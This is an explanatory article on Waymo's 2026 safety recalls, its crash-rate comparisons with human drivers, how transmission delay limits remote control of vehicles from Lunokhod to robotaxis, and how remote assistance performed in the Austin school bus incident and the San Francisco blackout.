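Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One, number 26E086, concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for it yet, so the interim repair was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had corrected in software before it filed the report.

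The cars were still off freeways on November 30, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that experts were wondering why the supposedly easiest roads seemed to be the hardest. Part of the answer may be that freeways are easy only under normal conditions. They have no crossings and few pedestrians, but a closure changes where a car is allowed to drive, and at freeway speeds the car has less time to work that out.

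### Which parts people designed and which parts learned

Waymo wrote these reports for a regulator, so it described the cars' behaviour and little of the code. People clearly set some of the parts involved. Waymo states that it designed the feature for priority vehicles, and its staff set the limits on weather and roads. The prediction method and the software that recognizes cones and signs are probably learned, or something close to it, since developers commonly train such software on recorded traffic, but Waymo confirms neither in the reports. It also doesn't explain how the cars ranked construction zones against other freeway hazards. Engineers could have set the weights by hand, or training could have produced them.

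In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether the difficulty of repairing these faults is a downside of switching to end-to-end machine learning, in which engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions together. The reports can't settle this question. The school bus report does describe a specific prediction method and a feature that relied on its output, so engineers could locate and correct the cause of at least that fault.

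More hand-written rules would have prevented some of these events, but others needed better perception or better predictions. At the school bus, a designed feature acted on a wrong conclusion drawn from the new predictions. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but responded too weakly. On the freeways, some cars may not have recognized the closure, in which case a rule against entering closed lanes would not have stopped them.

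### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers do. Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
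| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's cars had about 183, including crashes that other people caused. The cars did especially well at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The advantage was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

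Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of all operators of driverless cars. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the counties where its taxis operate, and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

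The comparison has other limits, some of which Waymo acknowledges. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Most importantly here, the human figures exclude freeways, so the 82% is not evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads from which California removed the cars.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and reached a similar conclusion, though with a smaller difference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers removed duplicate reports and then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes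 were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

The reduction in the IIHS study was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The results also depend on judgement. For example, if someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers counted the crash as one that people would probably not report. IIHS also criticized the federal data system because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo volunteers its mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

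Insurance claims are a further check, because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent car models with driver-assistance systems, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

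Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures may be incomplete because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. The school bus fault, for example, arrived with an update. But the overall reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer after 7.1 million miles, and the reduction was 82% after 271.3 million. An update can therefore make the cars worse at one task without much effect on the total. Reimer also points out that people work behind the scenes, so the figures measure the whole service, including remote staff and restrictions on where the cars go.

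### Why a good average and repeated failures are compatible

Most of the events in the recalls do not appear in the crash statistics because the cars did not hit anything. The cars still endangered people, especially children and road workers, when they passed school buses or entered closed lanes.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes would have stayed below the human rate even if these events had caused serious crashes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. If each of the 13 construction zone entries in April and May had also caused such a crash, the rate would have been 16/271.3, or about 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.21. If each of the 12 school bus citations had also involved such a crash, the rate would have reached about 0.10, half the human rate. A fleet could therefore have a better record than human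 drivers overall while being unacceptably dangerous in construction zones.

The recall reports do not give the number of construction closures the cars handled correctly, so thirteen entries could mean that they failed at one closure in ten or one in ten thousand. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass school buses illegally. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school bus recall, but the report does not give those rates. The public record therefore does not show whether Waymo's cars were worse than people in these situations.

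The failures clustered more than human ones do. Twelve of the 13 entries in spring happened on two days. The cars share their software, so when one misreads a closure, others that arrive at the same place are likely to misread it too. A human driver's mistake is less predictive of what the next driver will do. This clustering also makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule assumes that failures are independent.

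### What repair by recall can achieve

Shared software makes it faster to correct a fault across a fleet. Waymo replaced its faulty software for handling school buses in every car within 13 days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. If the correction works, every car benefits, including those that never met the problem.

But this kind of repair usually starts after something has gone wrong on a public road. In the school bus case, 44 days passed between the first known event and the first corrected car, and the cars kept driving in the meantime. Better monitoring can shorten this delay but not eliminate it, because a company first has to see an event and recognize that it is part of a pattern.

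Each repair also risks being too specific. The measures after Phoenix dealt with freeway closures that Waymo could learn about in advance, but a month later cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. The June software improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied to the November traffic break if the break was outside such a zone.

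Koopman argued in June that Waymo's quick fixes had now failed three times, for school buses, floods and construction zones, and asked why anyone should trust the next one. He thought Waymo should have investigated urgently after the first Phoenix entry, on April 11. The recall reports support him best on freeways, where cars entered closed lanes again after both the April measures and the June software. The reports are less clear on floods and school buses, because the flood report describes a single event and all 12 school bus citations date from before the last car received its new software. Waymo calls its November recalls standard steps in validating and refining its technology as it moves into more complex environments.

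Koopman also warns that temporary restrictions are hard to apply, because a company has to track hazards as they change. The difficulty depends on the restriction. A ban on all freeways is simple to apply, since a map shows which roads are freeways. Avoiding only the flooded roads or closed lanes requires someone to know where those are, and a burst pipe or an unannounced closure may not be on any list.

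Removing the cars from freeways therefore solves the immediate problem more reliably than the earlier repairs did, but makes the taxis less useful. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Showing that the cars can handle the closures they got wrong in October and November would be only part of that evidence.

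## When does a correction from afar arrive too late?

Waymo's recalls corrected its cars days or weeks after they had gone wrong. A remote worker can sometimes correct a robot while it is still going wrong, but only if the correction arrives in time. The delay has five parts:

- **Detection:** software on the robot, or a person watching its cameras, notices the trouble.
- **Outbound transmission:** data travels from the robot to the person.
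- **Waiting:** the person finishes other work.
- **Thought:** the person makes sense of the scene and chooses an answer.
- **Return transmission:** the answer travels back to the robot.

A correction can prevent harm only if these five together take less time than it takes for the harm to become irreversible.

A car at 11 metres per second, or about 25 miles per hour, travels 3.3 metres during a 0.3-second round trip of the signal. If a person takes ten seconds to answer, it travels 110 metres. Suppose an open trench is 40 metres ahead and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the correction has to arrive within the first 25 metres, or about 2.3 seconds. The network is fast enough, but a person who has just started looking at the scene probably isn't. If the car stops on its own and then asks, the person can usually take ten seconds or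 even ten minutes, unless the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

If a signal takes 20 minutes each way, a Mars rover driving 2 metres a minute travels 80 metres before even an instant reply could reach it. Perseverance usually waits much longer because it receives commands only about once a Martian day. Signal time can be a small part of the delay closer to Earth too. In 2002, Gross and colleagues had two geologists in California direct an all-terrain vehicle in the Canadian Arctic, with a human driver standing in for a future rover's software. The cameras typically took a few minutes to produce their images, and the satellite link added to the delay. A few seconds of signal time, as on the Moon, would have made little difference to the total.

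### Why late corrections can make an error grow

A late correction can do harm even when no crash is close, because it responds to an error that has since changed. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. The operator steers it back at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, which is the error from a time T ago:

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x′ is the rate at which the error changes, and k is how strongly the operator corrects. If k is 0.5 per second and the screen shows an error of 1 metre, the vehicle moves back at half a metre per second. Without a delay, any positive k brings the vehicle to the middle, and a larger k does it faster. With a delay, the operator may still be steering back after the vehicle has reached the middle, which carries it to the other side. These swings shrink over time if k is small enough and grow if k is too large.

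At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, the swings stay the same size, as in x = cos(kt). This error changes at the rate −k sin(kt), while the equation requires a rate of −k cos(kt − kT). These rates are equal when kT = π/2, because cos(kt − π/2) = sin(kt). The control is therefore stable only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57.

For the Moon, T is about 2.6 seconds, so k must be below 0.60 per second, which means an operator on Earth must remove the displayed error at a rate below 60% per second. For Mars, with T at 40 minutes, k must be below 0.039 per minute, or about 4% per minute. Near these limits, the vehicle would swing back and forth many times before settling. To avoid overshooting, kT must be no more than about 0.37, which lowers the limits to 14% per second for the Moon and just under 1% per minute for Mars. The Mars rate might be enough to correct something that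 drifts over many hours, but it is too slow for steering around a rock.

Stable control isn't necessarily safe, since a vehicle can leave a narrow lane before its swings die down. But an operator can do better than this equation by allowing for commands whose effects have not yet appeared on the screen. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, described what this would require of someone driving a vehicle on the Moon from Earth. The picture is 1.3 seconds old and a new command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive, so the driver has to add up the effects of the last 2.6 seconds of commands and steer for where the vehicle will be. Adams expected this to be easy at very low speeds and increasingly difficult at higher speeds or on rougher ground.

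### Move and wait

People who work with a delay often make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to do a simple task with a remote manipulator. They found that, in some circumstances, they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one. When Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested both simple and complex tasks, most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously.

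Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a mechanical arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape from one recorder to another. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. They did not know about the earlier studies and had no instructions on technique, but all three moved, then waited to see the result before moving again. They moved too far at first but improved with practice.

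A task took roughly as long as it would without a delay, plus the time spent waiting. If a 10-second task needs six waits, a 3.5-second delay adds 21 seconds and a 40-minute delay adds four hours. Precise work slows down the most because it needs many small movements, each followed by a wait. Black's operators also had trouble holding still while they waited, since even breathing could move the arm.

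*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study of robot-arm control for remote surgery, used delays of up to 2.5 seconds. It had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop people from pausing between movements, but surgeons and drivers often can't pause. This move-and-wait strategy works at any length of delay as long as the scene stays still while the operator waits. Wooden blocks stay still, but a pedestrian or a rover on a slippery slope may not.

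### Driving on the Moon

A crew of five on Earth controlled Lunokhod-1, an eight-wheeled Soviet rover that landed on the Moon in November 1970. *Lunokhod-1 Soviet Lunar Surface Vehicle* (Kassel, 1971) pieces together how the rover was operated from Soviet publications. In one example, the driver judges that the next 6 or 7 metres are safe, the crew chief gives the order, and the rover drives forward for no more than 27 seconds.

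According to Soviet sources, the rover responded to an event on the Moon after about 5 seconds, including 2.6 seconds of signal travel. Kassel assumed that it could safely travel about 1 metre, half its length, without control, which gives a maximum safe speed of 0.7 kilometres per hour. The driving example implies a normal speed of 0.93 kilometres per hour, so the rover was moving about as fast as the delay allowed.

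This calculation leaves out the wait for the next picture. The driver saw one still image every 3 to 20 seconds, and at 0.93 kilometres per hour the rover could travel about 5 metres during the longest wait. The crew partly dealt with this by checking the ground before each move, and the rover stopped by itself if it tilted too far or its wheel motors were working too hard. The crew still misjudged the size and distance of obstacles, and these errors were the main cause of dangerous situations during training.

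Lunokhod-1 covered about 10 kilometres, and its successor, Lunokhod-2, about 39 (Malenkov, Scott and colleagues, 2021, *50 Years of Lunokhod-1 and Lunar Roving Vehicle (LRV-1)*). These distances show that people can drive a vehicle on another world with a delay of a few seconds if they go slowly and nothing around it moves. According to Kassel, the chief designer of the spacecraft that carried Lunokhod-1 did not think this method would work on Mars. He expected a Mars rover to decide for itself how to get past obstacles, with controllers on Earth stepping in only in emergencies.

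Signal time had little to do with Lunokhod-2's end. Lakdawalla (2010) quotes an account in which the crew accidentally drove the rover into a small crater in poor visibility, and its open lid picked up soil from the crater wall. The lid carried the solar cells, but the loss of power was not serious. When the crew closed the lid for the lunar night, however, the soil fell onto the radiators that cooled the rover by day, and the rover later overheated. If this is right, the crew had much longer than 5 seconds to reconsider closing the lid, but probably didn't realize they needed to. But the evidence is mixed. LROC's *Lunokhod 2 Revisited*, from the camera team of a lunar orbiter, places the scrape on May 9, 1973, a day before the rover fell silent. Smithsonian Magazine describes a declassified report stressing that the rover's transmitters were well past their warranty by then.

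NASA has studied the same problem for its next lunar rover. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024) had people drive a simulated rover near the Moon's south pole.

| Delay | Average speed, including stops | Time to cover 6 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 km/h | 1 h 51 min |
| 4 seconds | 2.56 km/h | 2 h 21 min |
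| 6 seconds | 2.03 km/h | 2 h 57 min |
| 8 seconds | 1.76 km/h | 3 h 25 min |

Eight people drove the rover with no delay and with a 4-second delay. Their average speeds, not counting stops, were 3.80 and 3.55 kilometres per hour, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the slowest speed was ample for NASA's goal of covering 6 kilometres in 24 hours. With the delay, they mainly stopped more. They used the brake 3,873 times, compared with 453 without the delay, and five of the eight settled on a start-and-stop strategy much like move-and-wait. They hit rocks 959 times with the delay and 861 times without it, which could also be due to chance. But on steep, slippery slopes, they found it nearly impossible to react to a slip in time with the delay.

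Drivers in the 6- and 8-second tests had better displays and about three hours of training instead of half an hour, so those speeds probably understate the effect of the longer delays. The simulated radio link was also perfect, unlike a real one. With 8 seconds of delay, one driver flipped the rover in a crater. In another run, the rover got stuck on a crater rim, and the driver freed it with a burst of throttle while an astronaut in the simulation stood 4 to 5 metres in front of it.

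### Driving cars over a network

On Earth, delays are usually well under a second, but cars go faster and have less room. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), researchers had an operator drive a vehicle remotely and measured how far its wheels were from the lane borders when it stopped. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, a wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the border in three trials on a banked road. When software assisted the operator, errors still grew with delay and speed but were much smaller.

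A faster network would not remove all of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with a car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was usually low but reached 0.75 seconds, and the paper attributes the steering response largely to the car's own controls. It considers the system safe below 20 kilometres per hour, a speed at which a car covers about 4 metres in 0.75 seconds. This limit is a judgement, since the study did not test the speed at which the driver would lose control.

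*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports on a man who drove using signals from his brain. His average lag was 0.2 seconds in a simulated town, 0.75 on a real obstacle course and 1.33 at Mcity, a test site. His scores fell almost in a straight line as the lag rose, with a correlation of −0.95. But the typical lag differed from course to course, so his scores may have fallen because the courses with longer lags were harder.

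*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarizes earlier research indicating that remote driving works better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. A driver can learn to turn the wheel half a second early if the delay is always half a second, but can't know how early to turn if it could be anywhere from a tenth of a second to a full second.

### What designers can do about delay

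A predictive display does Adams's sum for the operator by showing where the robot will be once it has carried out the commands already on their way. NASA's drivers with longer delays had a circle on their map that predicted the rover's path, and with an 8-second delay they used it to plan turns about 12 seconds ahead. Some systems let the operator drive a simulated robot that responds at once, while the real one follows later. The prediction is only as good as the computer's model of the robot and the ground, so if the model omits a patch of soft sand, the simulated rover will not slow down there.

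Operators can also give higher-level commands, such as a destination, and leave the steering to the robot. One command can replace dozens of moves and waits because the robot corrects small errors without consulting the operator. But the robot has to correctly identify what the command refers to. "Pass the parked van on the left" is little help if the software has classified the van as part of a wall, or if the van drives off before the command arrives.

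With shared control, a person steers and the robot adjusts or blocks dangerous commands. Lunokhod-1's automatic stops were a crude form of this, as is the sonar robot's check on its predicted course. Such a robot can react faster than any distant person, but only to dangers its sensors and software can recognize.

Slowing down is the simplest remedy. It shortens the distance a robot covers during the delay. It also makes steering more stable by lowering k, because the same turn of the wheels moves a slower vehicle sideways less each second. NASA's drivers noticed that, with a 6-second delay, they overcorrected a lot at speeds above 1 metre per second. But slowing down gains the robot no time against a truck coming towards it. Someone also has to choose a slow enough speed, which depends on what might be ahead.

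Crandall and Goodrich recommend shared control for short delays and full autonomy for the longest. They add a rule of thumb that the more autonomous a robot is, the fewer kinds of task it can handle, which is the main difficulty for novel situations. The longer the delay, the more a robot has to rely on its own model of the scene, and that model is weakest where the scene is new. A remote operator may understand the scene better, but has only an old picture of it. Asking for help therefore works best when the robot can stop safely before it asks.

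### Lost contact and later repairs

A robot that has lost contact may never get an answer, so it needs an instruction for what to do when no answer comes. Lunokhod-1 stopped when a set time had passed since its last command, which also kept it still during crew changes. A robot can't immediately tell a late message from a lost one, so its designers have to choose how long it should wait. A remotely driven car moving at 11 metres per second travels 11 metres before it starts to brake if it waits one second, and 2.2 metres if it waits 0.2 seconds. With the shorter wait, however, it may brake for every brief interruption and surprise the driver behind.

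Other corrections, such as Waymo's recalls, come too late for the robot that needed them but still help the rest of the fleet if they arrive before those cars meet the same problem. A single rover on Mars benefits from a late correction only if it survived the mistake.

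## How well does asking a distant human work for driverless taxis?

A taxi that stops before it requests help can usually wait a few seconds for an answer. Whether the help works then depends on whether the answer is right and how many other cars need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than Waymo's remote workers could answer promptly. Less than a month later, in January 2026, a remote worker gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus.

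Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The companies describe similar procedures but leave out some of the most useful numbers.

### What happens during a request

The vehicle's software usually initiates the request for remote help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a driverless Aurora truck might request it. A Waymo car may also request help as an extra safeguard when it could confidently proceed alone. In Tesla's vehicles, passengers can request help too.

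Waymo's system sends each car's request to an available worker trained for that type of question. The worker answers, typically within seconds, and returns to a shared pool rather than watching a particular car. This lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but the worker has not seen what led up to the request.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its remote workers a tool that shows the car's visual and audio data and its planned actions. Motional's workers can view data from the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. In one of Motional's examples, a car encounters unusual traffic controls near a pickup area, stops, and sends the worker its proposed plan. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. Some of Waymo's requests to its workers are much simpler, such as a request to check whether a car is clean.

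The car's software then decides whether to follow the advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a worker suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited until the way was clear. Waymo also says that its cars do not rely on remote workers to avoid collisions.

Tesla goes further than the others by letting its workers drive a car themselves if everything else has failed, so that they can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road. A worker can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

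Remote workers can also do things that a car cannot do itself. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries, a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had already stopped by then, so the worker had time to help.

### How many workers there are and how quickly they answer

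In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its remote workers were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, so the same number of workers on duty would now have 64 cars each. Waymo expects requests for help to grow more slowly than the miles its cars drive, because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

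Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the worker:

| Company | One-way delay | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
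| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |

Markey's office criticizes Waymo for using workers abroad, partly because their delay is two-thirds longer than domestic workers'. But the difference is only a tenth of a second, which hardly matters when the car is stopped. Its report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The lack of a limit matters more for Tesla, because its workers may be steering a car at 10 mph, which travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

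Waymo says the whole exchange, including the worker's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Markey had also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not provide it. The worst case would have been more informative, because an average over millions of miles can stay low even if the answers take far too long on one bad evening.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo considers the number a trade secret and thinks it reveals little, because its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before a worker answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Its cars now need help with different things, but these percentages don't show whether they need it less often.

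Waymo's staffing roughly limits how often its cars can get an answer from a person. The cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration, 70 people working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles. The real rate is presumably much lower, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is one answer in 30 miles or one in 3,000.

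Markey's office wants to know how often the cars request help because frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. That reasoning seems too simple, since a car that requests help often may just be designed to be cautious. The number matters more for emergencies, because it would help outsiders estimate how many cars would get stuck if nobody could answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

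At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account of what followed:

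1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

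Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. The Waymo had driven more cautiously than the other five until it received the wrong answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker said no. Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether the images were out of date. Neither seems a likely explanation. The worker was in Michigan, while the criticism about licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Old images would explain the answer only if they showed the bus before it turned its signals on. One guess is that the worker misread the scene, perhaps because other traffic was moving past the bus.

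The companies' main defence is that a car can reject bad advice. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says its taxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This defence is reasonable when a worker suggests a path, because the car can check whether a cyclist is in the way. It is weakest when the car needs help interpreting what it detects, as in Austin. The car there could check that the road ahead was physically clear, but if it could not tell whether the signals were active, it had little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

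Waymo's recall the month before had made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than keeping out of its way. Presumably, this could help only if the car accepted that the bus was loading. Designers could add a stricter rule that keeps the car stopped whenever its own software detects a stop arm, whatever the worker says. The car would then sometimes wait for a bus with a broken stop arm, which is annoying but much less dangerous than passing a bus that is loading.

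A car could also ask two workers before abandoning a precaution. If, for illustration, each worker wrongly answered "No" once in 1,000 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million cases. But both would be looking at the same images, so the real improvement would be smaller. Asking both would also double the work for each such request.

Audacy reports that the NTSB has since expanded its investigation to include a March 25 incident in which a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so a full explanation may not come before 2027.

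### Too many questions in San Francisco

During the power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic signals, but when they also asked a person for confirmation, they waited until the person replied. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the following timeline:

- **Noon:** Traffic signals begin to fail, and the cars cope without notable problems.
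- **About 3 pm:** Waymo starts sending cars back to its depots because its own buildings are losing power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers take longer.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some reports describe these stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the car after the others.

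Even so, some of the stops had serious consequences. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electrical fire that had caused the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The power cut had therefore overwhelmed both the workers who respond to the cars and those who take calls from emergency services. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's leadership himself.

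Waymo described the combination of circumstances as a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, disagreed, telling Axios that "this is not an edge case" because California often loses power. Both have a point, since Waymo was familiar with dark traffic signals but not with getting so many questions about them at once.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The backlog is consistent with that, but the cars' behaviour while they waited also mattered. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether a car qualifies for Level 4 automation if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. A Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without help. Aurora, by contrast, requires that a missing reply not affect a truck's safety, and says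 the truck would respond by, for example, pulling off the freeway.

Even if Waymo's claim about the "vast majority" of its requests is accurate, the public can learn little from it about the requests that caused trouble during the blackout. A car that can resolve its own question while it waits does not need a fast answer, but at some dark signals the cars stayed put until a worker replied.

### Why staffing for an average day fails

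A simple model shows how the backlog could arise. All its numbers are invented except the 70 workers. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose cars across the country normally make 70 requests a minute, independently of each other. The number in a given minute will typically differ from the average by about √70, or 8. A minute with more than 140 requests would practically never happen, so the staff would seem more than large enough.

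But in a blackout, many cars ask for help at the same time. If 1,000 cars ask at once and workers answer 140 requests a minute, the last car waits about seven minutes. The workers would soon clear this burst, but more requests would follow because a car that has crossed one dark signal will soon reach another.

Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, and each reaches a dark signal every four minutes of driving and requests confirmation every time. Without any waiting, they would make 200 requests a minute. If requests from elsewhere take up half of the workers' time, the workers can answer only 70 of these a minute. The queue grows until the cars spend so much time waiting that they make only 70 requests a minute in total. Each car then makes a request every 11.4 minutes (800/70). It drives for four of those minutes and waits for the other 7.4, or about 65% of the time.

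Waymo would need at least 135 workers to keep up with all the requests, nearly twice as many as now. Alternatively, the cars could ask for help at only one dark signal in three, which would reduce their requests to about 67 a minute. Changing a software setting is much faster than finding 65 more trained people on a Saturday evening, but the cars would cross more intersections without a human checking first.

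The model also suggests that total staffing alone does not explain Waymo's difficulty. Its cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the crossings had happened within two hours and each had involved a request, there would have been only about 60 requests a minute. Seventy workers taking 30 seconds per request should have been able to keep up. Perhaps the answers took longer, fewer people were on duty, or only some of them were trained to answer this question. Stuck cars may also have sent repeated requests.

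Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays longer than a shortage of workers alone would. He observed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. If workers answer a car in the middle of a jam before the one at the front, the answer does not help until the front car moves. Handling each request separately could therefore waste much of the workers' time. Waymo has not published enough detail to show how much this contributed to the delays. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

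### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers could respond sooner. It could also mark a region as having a blackout and send this information to the cars there, so that they needed to ask for confirmation less often. In the model, the blackout information reduces demand on the workers instead of adding staff.

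These changes should help in the next power cut. But the alert and the regional marking only deal with dark signals, and an earthquake or a wildfire could lead hundreds of cars to ask about something else. Zoox describes a more general approach, in which it monitors how busy its workers are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. This does not require anyone to predict what the cars will ask about, although someone still has to react before the queue grows too long.

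Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents but could not tell city supervisors how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told them that its workers' location had made no difference during the blackout. This is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second of delay cannot explain waits of several minutes. City officials also wanted Waymo's software to receive their notices about areas to avoid, but Waymo did not commit to that at the hearing.

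Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for new standards for major events and emergencies. St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026) reports that in November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived. Pausing early avoids a rush of requests for remote help, but it works only for events that can be foreseen, such as storms, which excludes earthquakes.

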